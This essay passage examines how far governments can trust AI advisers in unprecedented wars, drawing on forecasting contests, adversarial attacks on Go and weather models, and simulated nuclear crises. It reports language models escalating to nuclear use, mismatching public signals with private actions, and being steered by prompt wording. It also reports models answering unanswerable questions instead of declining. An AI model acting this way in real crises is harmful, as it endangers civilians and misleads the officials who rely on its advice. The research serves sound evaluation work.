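An unreliable system can also be valuable if something reliable checks its work. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of output from a simplified climate simulation. The AI misjudged how often extreme heat waves occur in that simulation, even for events expected every few decades. The researchers then ran 400 copies of the simulation to generate the weather and used the AI only to pick out the copies heading for a heat wave. They duplicated these, dropped less promising ones, and adjusted the probabilities to allow for the selection. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with roughly a hundredth of the usual computing for the rarest events.

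On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The models had no existing proof to copy, but nobody has to trust the models because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month, both proofs come in versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

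With a strict checker, even a very poor success rate is enough. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and 500 attempts, this is 99.3%. The checker throws out the failures, and the only cost is computing time.

A weak checker changes the result completely. Suppose it passes every good answer but also a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of passed answers that are good is then

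*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1% of an AI adviser's answers are good, and a check passes all of them. If the check also passes 1 in 10,000 bad answers, about 99% of the answers that pass are good. If it passes 10% of bad answers, only about 9% are, and more attempts mostly produce more bad answers that pass. A staff exercise with an hour to check a plan for an unprecedented war would probably let through more than one bad plan in ten. With a check that weak, the minister depends on how often the adviser's plans are good before they are checked. If half are good, about 91% of the plans that pass the 10% check will be good.

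Some successes of general AI models come without a formal proof. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. Of these tests, it is the closest to a change of rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

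That is very fast progress on a kind of novelty that weather forecasts can't test, so any fixed claim about what AI can't handle looks unreliable, including those based on weather. The 30-point gap between the set-ups also matters, because a ministry could test an AI adviser in one set-up and then use it in another. But a player in these games quickly finds out what a move does, and a wrong one does little harm, whereas the minister's first move may start the war.

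The ability to check an answer before acting on it therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between these successes and strategy. Nobody can check a cyclone forecast before ordering an evacuation, but officials rely on it because forecasters have scored thousands of earlier forecasts against what happened. Either a check in advance or a long record of similar cases can justify trust, and a minister facing an unprecedented war has neither. Strategy also involves an enemy, while weather, proofs and these games do not.

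### Opponents who look for the weak spot

Go programs are a clear example of AI that is far better than people but still easy to beat in a particular way. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker played ordinary Go badly, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It let KataGo surround one of its groups, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

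KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions of this kind. In 2024 a follow-up study tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different neural network design. Some protected well against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. The result is old by AI standards, and today's defences may be better, but stopping every known attack is little evidence that a defence will stop the next one.

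An accuracy figure can overstate how reliable a system will be against an opponent. If a program misjudges one position in 10,000, a player who isn't looking for that position will hardly ever reach it, but one who knows about it can aim for it in every game. AlphaGo's strange but strong move 37 is an encouraging sign that machines can find good unfamiliar moves, but a commander also has to worry that an enemy will find the machine's errors and exploit them.

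*Forecasting Fails* (2025) reports that AI weather models are highly vulnerable to deliberate changes in the data they start from. An attacker could alter that data to make a model predict a false storm or miss a real one.

The comparison with war has limits. KataGo's attackers could practise against it repeatedly, while an enemy may have no access to a classified adviser. The enemy could still practise on a similar commercial model, however, and the Go trick did carry over to other programs. Human commanders also fall for deception, but they vary more than copies of a program, which all have the same weak spot.

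### A test for strategic advice

Unlike a weather model, a language model is trained on text that includes theories, histories and arguments about events that never happened, and it can reason through a new case step by step. We therefore can't estimate the size of its errors in a war from the size of the errors in the weather studies, but the pattern probably does carry over. An AI adviser should be more reliable about a blockade in a new sea, if the causes at work are the same, than about an exchange of fire far faster than any before. An adviser that scores well on everyday cases and shows no sign of doubt may still fail in an extreme one.

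Researchers could test this more directly. Removing every mention of blockades from a language model's training text would be expensive and nearly impossible to do completely, but they can create novelty instead. They could write a war game with weapons and rules that appear in no book, let an AI adviser and teams of experienced officers learn it over many rounds, and then change one thing at a time:

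- move the same conflict to a different map;
- combine two weapons that had appeared only separately;
- make the forces ten times larger than in any earlier round;
- raise the time a ceasefire order takes from five seconds to ninety;
- give the opposing side a week to practise against the adviser.

Each adviser, human or machine, would state its confidence before each game. The test would not need many games. If an adviser's plans succeed in 80% of 100 familiar games and 60% of 100 changed ones, the 20-point difference is more than three times its standard error of about 6 points.

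The comparison with officers matters most. If a change of rules lowers both success rates by the same amount, it gives no reason to rely less on the machine and more on people. If it lowers only the machine's, that is the evidence the case for human judgement has lacked. The machine's stated confidence matters almost as much, because an adviser that becomes less sure as it gets worse is much safer than one that, like the retrained FourCastNet, gives no warning.

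People would still have written the rules, and a real war could depart from them in ways nobody thought of. The results would be most useful as a minimum, as the transport figures were for Sweden's reactors. If an adviser loses 20 points when its designers change one rule in a game, users should expect it to lose at least that much when an enemy changes several.

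## How well AI systems and people forecast events without precedent

If a change of rules makes an AI adviser less accurate, the minister still needs to know whether people would do better. His officers and diplomats have never seen a war between AI-equipped powers either. Forecasting contests offer the best comparison so far, because people and machines answer the same questions and their forecasts can be checked against what happened. But these contests test only forecasting, and advice also involves choosing what to do.

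### What people have managed

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. From the mid-1980s to 2003 they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, often on whether something such as a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average they did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time.

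Some people do much better. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters" (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). But most of the tournament's questions looked a year ahead or less, and many had close parallels in the past.

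The best evidence on how people forecast something new comes from their forecasts about AI. In 2022 the institute, a research group that works with Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first 38 answers with events. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

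| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results share a cause, faster progress than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. People also overestimated progress in some cases. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a rule that predicted no change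 or one that extended the current trend.

The institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term forecasting scores and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So even the best record on everyday questions may not help the minister decide which human adviser to believe about an unprecedented war.

A later panel run by the institute forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. The panel had almost no past cases to go on, as people had solved only one of the seven, and the problems had been open for roughly a century on average. In 2025 the median specialist and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20%. The superforecaster Dan Mayland said 40%, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had suggested that a solution might be a year and a half away.

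In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected that proof in 2035. Progress on these problems was slow over the past century, when only people worked on them.

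Neither result counts for the panel's question yet, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prizes. Mayland had noticed this rule and put the chance by 2027 at only 2%. Reading the rules this carefully helps forecasters win contests, but it would not have prepared anyone for what AI did in 2026.

The panel also forecast slow progress on a question about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was about three and a half hours among both specialists and superforecasters. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos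 had already reached three hours and six minutes.

### Level with professionals on everyday questions

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best of the AI programs, or bots, that people enter. It compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question,

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

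where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the professionals say 80% and the bots 60%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or −29. If it doesn't, the bots gave the true outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 20%, so the bots score +69. The score punishes confident mistakes heavily.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average for each round:

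| Round | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

An average of −20 means that when the professionals gave the true outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time, so the summer result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, so the best individual forecasters are still human. But people took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

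The conditions favoured the professionals. In the spring round, which *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses, they had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had to answer within 90 minutes. A minister with an hour to decide would get a forecast from the bots nearly as good as in that round, but the professionals would have to rush theirs.

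Results from other contests also indicate that the gap has closed. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he retracted this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but when he wrote the retraction, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places that September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

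The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing forecasting test. Some of its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices and counts of violent events, and AI had caught up with superforecasters on those by May. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and many of these questions concern one-off events that call for judgement. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions as well. The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

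Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, and it cites a large lead that Metaculus's professionals have since lost. But its point about prices is fair. None of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. An hour into a clash between two uncrewed fleets, the only market price might come from traders who are also guessing.

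So the minister has little reason to give AI more or less weight than people on everyday questions. These contests were not designed to test whether AI's errors or people's grow faster in an unprecedented war.

### Most contest questions have a past

In the spring, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, what gasoline would cost in April, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Each question has a usable base rate from earlier quarters, earlier prices or other companies' filings. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no", usually because things stayed as they were. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for gasoline prices, but it may be dangerous when events move fast, as with two fleets that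 return fire within four seconds.

A contest like this could miss a serious weakness in forecasting events without precedent. The spring average came from 99 questions and had a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.6 points. If two of those questions had concerned events without precedent, and the bots had lost each by 50 points, their average would have fallen by only about one point, too little to distinguish from luck. A weakness among the professionals would be just as hard to detect.

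### Eleven moments in the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied a case closer to the minister's situation. They tested five language models on the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, all of which are now less capable than the leading models.

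The researchers chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, 2026, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. They based the choice on news reports and on interviews in which five people in the Middle East described the events they remembered most vividly. For each moment, the models received only news published before it, a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. Nobody filtered or summarised the articles, so the models had to cope with repetition and contradiction, as a real staff would. The models then gave probabilities for 42 questions that events could settle and answered five open questions about where the war was heading.

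For each of the 42 questions, the score is 1 − |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the model's probability and *y* is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
| Crossing thresholds and drawing in other countries | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
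| Energy and markets | 9 | Will natural gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | Will Iran begin to pursue ceasefire talks? | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are better at tracing economic and logistical effects than at judging the intentions of several governments at once. In one example of good economic reasoning, Claude pointed out that insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz in practice by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran never physically blocked it. The models did worst on the questions for March 3, when nine countries were already involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. They averaged 0.55 on those questions, compared with 0.72 overall, and Claude scored 0.35, which was worse than if it had answered 50% each time.

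But the difference between themes may be partly due to how hard the questions were. It was easy to predict that attacks on refineries and tankers would make oil prices volatile, or that countries cut off from Qatar's gas would look for other suppliers. Whether several countries would start ground operations was much harder to foresee. Without people's answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the models were weak at forecasting politics or those political questions were just harder.

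The score also rewards exaggeration, so it is a weak measure of calibration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that estimates 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while one that estimates 100% can expect 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold estimates can inflate the score. This may be why GPT-5.4, which gave cautious estimates, came last with 0.63, while the much smaller Qwen model tied for first with 0.75.

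#### The precedent from June 2025

We learn more from how the models treated the most obvious precedent than from their scores. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran in a 12-day war, and Iran responded with restraint. An adviser that could only repeat the past would have predicted restraint again. When the new strikes began, Claude and Gemini both argued that the earlier war was a poor guide, because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and had less reason to hold back. This counts against Felin's view that language models can only reproduce patterns from their training text, although the news articles may have contained the same argument.

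The models still relied partly on past patterns. On the eve of the strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to a diplomatic outcome because mediators were reporting progress. GPT-5.4 later predicted measured retaliation from Iran because its past retaliation had usually been measured. Early in the war, the models mostly predicted that the fighting would ease within weeks, but several moved to later dates over the following days. Gemini, for example, first predicted a decisive period of two to four weeks, then four to eight weeks of intense combat. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should have made a larger revision the first time, but one war is not enough to show that the models are biased.

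#### Questions without deadlines

Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event to happen, and counted it as a "no" if it had not happened by their cut-off. But many of the questions, such as whether the United States could deploy ground forces, had no deadline. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each week, its chance of happening within 12 weeks is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A model's answer of 46% may be exactly right for the next three months, yet the researchers would score it as a forecast for the next week or two. They accept that a different window could change the results, and they have published the models' answers so that others can rescore them later.

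Hindsight may also have made the test easier. The researchers chose which moments to ask about after the war had begun, when they knew which events had turned out to matter. A question about Gulf airspace pointed the model to a topic that a minister on February 27 would have had to think of himself. The study may also have failed to keep later news out of the prompts. In one quoted answer for February 28, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on March 3. Either the prompt included later news or the researchers filed the answer under the wrong date.

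### Right 96% of the time, and wrong about every escalation

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on conflicts in 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. In the main test, they received only the country's name and the dates.

Four of the countries, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, get far more English-language news coverage per violent event than the rest. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 test cases from these four, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama made the opposite mistake, predicting escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, which include Myanmar and South Sudan. Both models' predictions seem to have depended on the country's reputation and not on the date.

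GPT-4o was still right in 115 of the 120 cases, or 96%. Nemkova compared it with a simple regression, a statistical formula fitted to earlier months, which used 11 measures of recent violence but not the country's identity. The regression caught all five escalations but raised 17 false alarms, so it was right in only 86% of cases. A minister worried about war would much prefer the regression, but he would choose GPT-4o if he looked only at the percentage of correct answers.

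The comparison was hard on GPT-4o, because the regression could see the recent violence. When Nemkova gave GPT-4o counts of events over the previous three months, it caught three of the five. But in the least covered countries it did worse with the counts than without them. Its F1 score there fell from 0.32 to 0.17. (F1 combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and runs from 0 to 1.)

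Five escalations are too few to measure anything precisely, and both models are far behind today's, which can search the news. These were also flare-ups in countries with years of data, so the study offers little direct evidence about wars without precedent. It does give the minister an easy way to check an AI adviser, by comparing it with a simple formula on the rare events he cares about. He should test his human advisers the same way, since Tetlock's experts did poorly against simple rules.

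### Knowing when there is no basis for a number

The contests suggest which everyday questions bots forecast best. In Metaculus's spring round, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the pattern fits ForecastBench, where AI caught up first on questions from published data. These comparisons group questions by format, topic or source rather than by how new the event was, so they can't show whether bots are overconfident about new events.

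The contests also never test whether a forecaster can recognise a question it has no basis for answering. Metaculus's bots have to submit a number to score, and Li and colleagues' prompt told the models to end with a probability. The minister can't tell from a probability alone how much the forecaster knows. Someone may say 50% about a fair coin because they know how coins behave, and 50% about a clash of robot fleets because they have no better estimate. The minister can tell the two apart by asking how one more piece of news would change the estimate. Learning that the last toss came up heads should not change the estimate for the coin, but a report that one fleet has stopped firing might move the estimate for the clash to 10%.

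Direct tests of whether models decline to answer when they should have had discouraging results, though the tests are old. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta gave 20 language models questions that had no answer, lacked necessary information or rested on a false assumption. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average.

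Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued the same year that ordinary tests encourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess. They proposed a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. The minister's staff could state such a rule when they ask for a firm yes or no. It would work only if the model can roughly judge how likely it is to be wrong, and whether it can is uncertain when a situation is new.

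People also give numerical forecasts when they are unsure which evidence applies. When the interviewer asked Mayland whether AI's progress on mathematical tests was a useful reference class for the Millennium Prize Problems, he answered "I don't know", but he still gave 40% for 2030. Such advice may be most useful when it includes both a number and an admission of what the number is based on.

### What a fair test would need

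A fair test would start with questions that people write before the events, each with a deadline. Independent judges would rate how new each event would be before anyone makes a forecast, because almost anything looks either obvious or unheard-of afterwards. The test would then need:

- people and AI systems working from the same news, once with an hour to answer and once with three days;
- simple rules, such as "no change" and "the trend continues", as a third competitor;
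- a score that rewards honest probabilities, such as the logarithmic one Metaculus uses;
- a fixed version of each AI system, so that the results describe something a government can actually use;
- separate results for each level of newness, including how often each competitor was confident and wrong.

Testing models on past crises would be quicker, but the training data of today's models includes how those crises ended. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to ignore an outcome does not reliably keep that outcome from influencing its forecast.

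The hardest requirement to meet is the number of events. To detect a five-point gap between people and AI on new events, with the gap twice its standard error, testers would need about 53 independent questions if scores were spread as widely as in Metaculus's spring 2026 round. They would need about 280 if the spread were as wide as in the second quarter of 2025. New events probably produce a wide spread, because forecasters disagree and make large errors on them.

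Questions about the same crisis are not independent, because a forecaster who misjudges one side's intentions will get many of them wrong together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), then by the formula for groups of advisers, 20 questions about one crisis are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about four, independent questions. At the same correlation, Li and colleagues' 42 questions about Iran are equivalent to fewer than five. The testers would need between 13 and 67 separate crises.

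Wars will not supply that many soon, and by the time they did, the AI systems in the test would be long out of date. The testers would have to include other new kinds of events, such as the first run on a new form of digital money or the first outbreak of an engineered disease. Savers and viruses would not study the forecaster and act to prove it wrong, as an enemy might. The results would therefore tell us more about whether people or AI systems are better at forecasting new events than about how often either would be right in a war.

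## What AI systems have recommended in crises

An adviser can forecast well and still give bad advice, because a recommendation also depends on which options the adviser considers, what it assumes and what it is trying to achieve. A minister therefore has to look at what AI systems recommend when war is close, as well as how often their forecasts come true. Almost all the evidence on those recommendations comes from simulations. The best-known real case, which predates language models, is a computer program that the Soviet Union used in the early 1980s to warn of an American nuclear attack.

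### The KGB's warning program

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using the program VRYAN in 1979. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and Western writers usually shorten it to RYAN. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government released, with cuts, in 2015.

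RYAN's database held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated it, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program turned these data into a score, Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which was 45 by 1984. The experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and would have liked 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

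So KGB analysts, not RYAN, estimated the chance of an attack. They assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger, and no amount of data on currency reserves could test that assumption. RYAN's score may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. Later American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. But the board took it for granted that the United States was not going to start a war.

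The program's effect on Soviet leaders is unclear. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, reportedly received its results every month. A partly censored passage of the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. However, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the score. The board suspected that the leaders took the program seriously partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate that the board quotes, RYAN's results may have added to the alarm at KGB headquarters. The same estimate traced the KGB's search for signs of an attack to worried politicians, so the program may have been more a result of the alarm than a cause of it.

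In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, recommended not raising American readiness. A later review by a presidential advisory board called this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviet leaders might be. Historians still argue about how frightened those leaders were. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group, considers the war scare real, while a 1987 American intelligence estimate concluded that the top leaders did not seriously expect a surprise attack in peacetime.

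### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Researchers began testing language models in simulated crises before today's models existed. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models tended to escalate in sudden jumps with no clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter later repeated part of this experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

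*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer test of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The signal and the action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

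No model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, not even a minimal concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes that Payne could follow up.

The results changed sharply when the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

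| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but when there was a deadline it escalated just before time ran out. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing its record of making threats it didn't carry out. GPT-5.2 then ordered a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. Gemini and Claude both relied on GPT-5.2's earlier behavior, which was a poor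 guide to what it did near the deadline.

These numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, splits as lopsided as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still occur about 6% of the time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. He thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines caused it.

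Some of the change was also reasonable under the game's rules. A side that is losing on the final turn has nothing left to protect, whereas a real country that loses a strait still does. The minister's staff risk making a real crisis resemble the game if they tell the AI that "the strait must be open by Friday". They could ask once with the date and once without it, and compare the answers.

The models' instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable, and in some scenarios they warned a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted that warning as a reason to press ahead. No people played the same games, so we don't know how often humans given those instructions would have made concessions.

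### Asking for a recommendation

In Payne's games the models played leaders, with reputations and ambitions to protect. An adviser's job is different, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested it more directly. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that sells planning software to the American military. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

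In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model.

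These figures are much lower than Payne's partly because they count single answers, while Payne's count whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 1 − 0.98^31, or 47%, of games. That is half the rate Payne found, and the rest of the gap may come from playing a leader, facing an opponent who escalates or having a different list of options. A low rate per answer can therefore add up to a high risk if a government asks for advice every hour of a long crisis.

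The models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time but changed nothing else.

| Model | All five answers match | Answers include both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
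| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five matching answers on 43% of prompts is more consistent than it sounds. A model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on only 42% of them. But that model would give at least four matching answers on 82% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%. So the models are fairly consistent on some prompts and closer to random on others.

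The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. This may be reasonable, since an adviser should take account of countries' real strategies. Pakistan's relies on threatening early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the models could also be repeating stereotypes.

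Choosing a model therefore partly means choosing a policy, as Drinkall (2025) argues in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. The older model Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets in each of Drinkall's conflict simulations, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A model's caution in one area also doesn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the benchmark's crises, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models.

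The fixed list of options left out some answers the models would have given. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of the 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

### Changing the advice without changing the crisis

Elbaum and Panter think the warnings about escalation have gone too far, because users can easily control it. They reran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each set-up. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average with no changes was 6.37.

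Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to almost zero cut the average score by 48%. Adding a sentence or so asking the model to think privately about its strategy before acting also lowered the score. It fell by 28% when the model was asked to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and by 57% when it was asked about ways to de-escalate. In the second case, nuclear attacks disappeared. Adding a short summary of research on escalation had little effect.

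This is useful for anyone who has already decided to avoid escalation. It doesn't show that the advice improved, because the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a country that surrendered at once would have scored very well. A low temperature makes answers more consistent by favouring the most likely one, which may be wrong. A single sentence can probably also make a model more warlike. In the nuclear benchmark, telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's share of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2, though most of the models changed little. Whoever writes the instructions, perhaps a junior officer or the company that sold the software, can influence the recommendation without the minister knowing.

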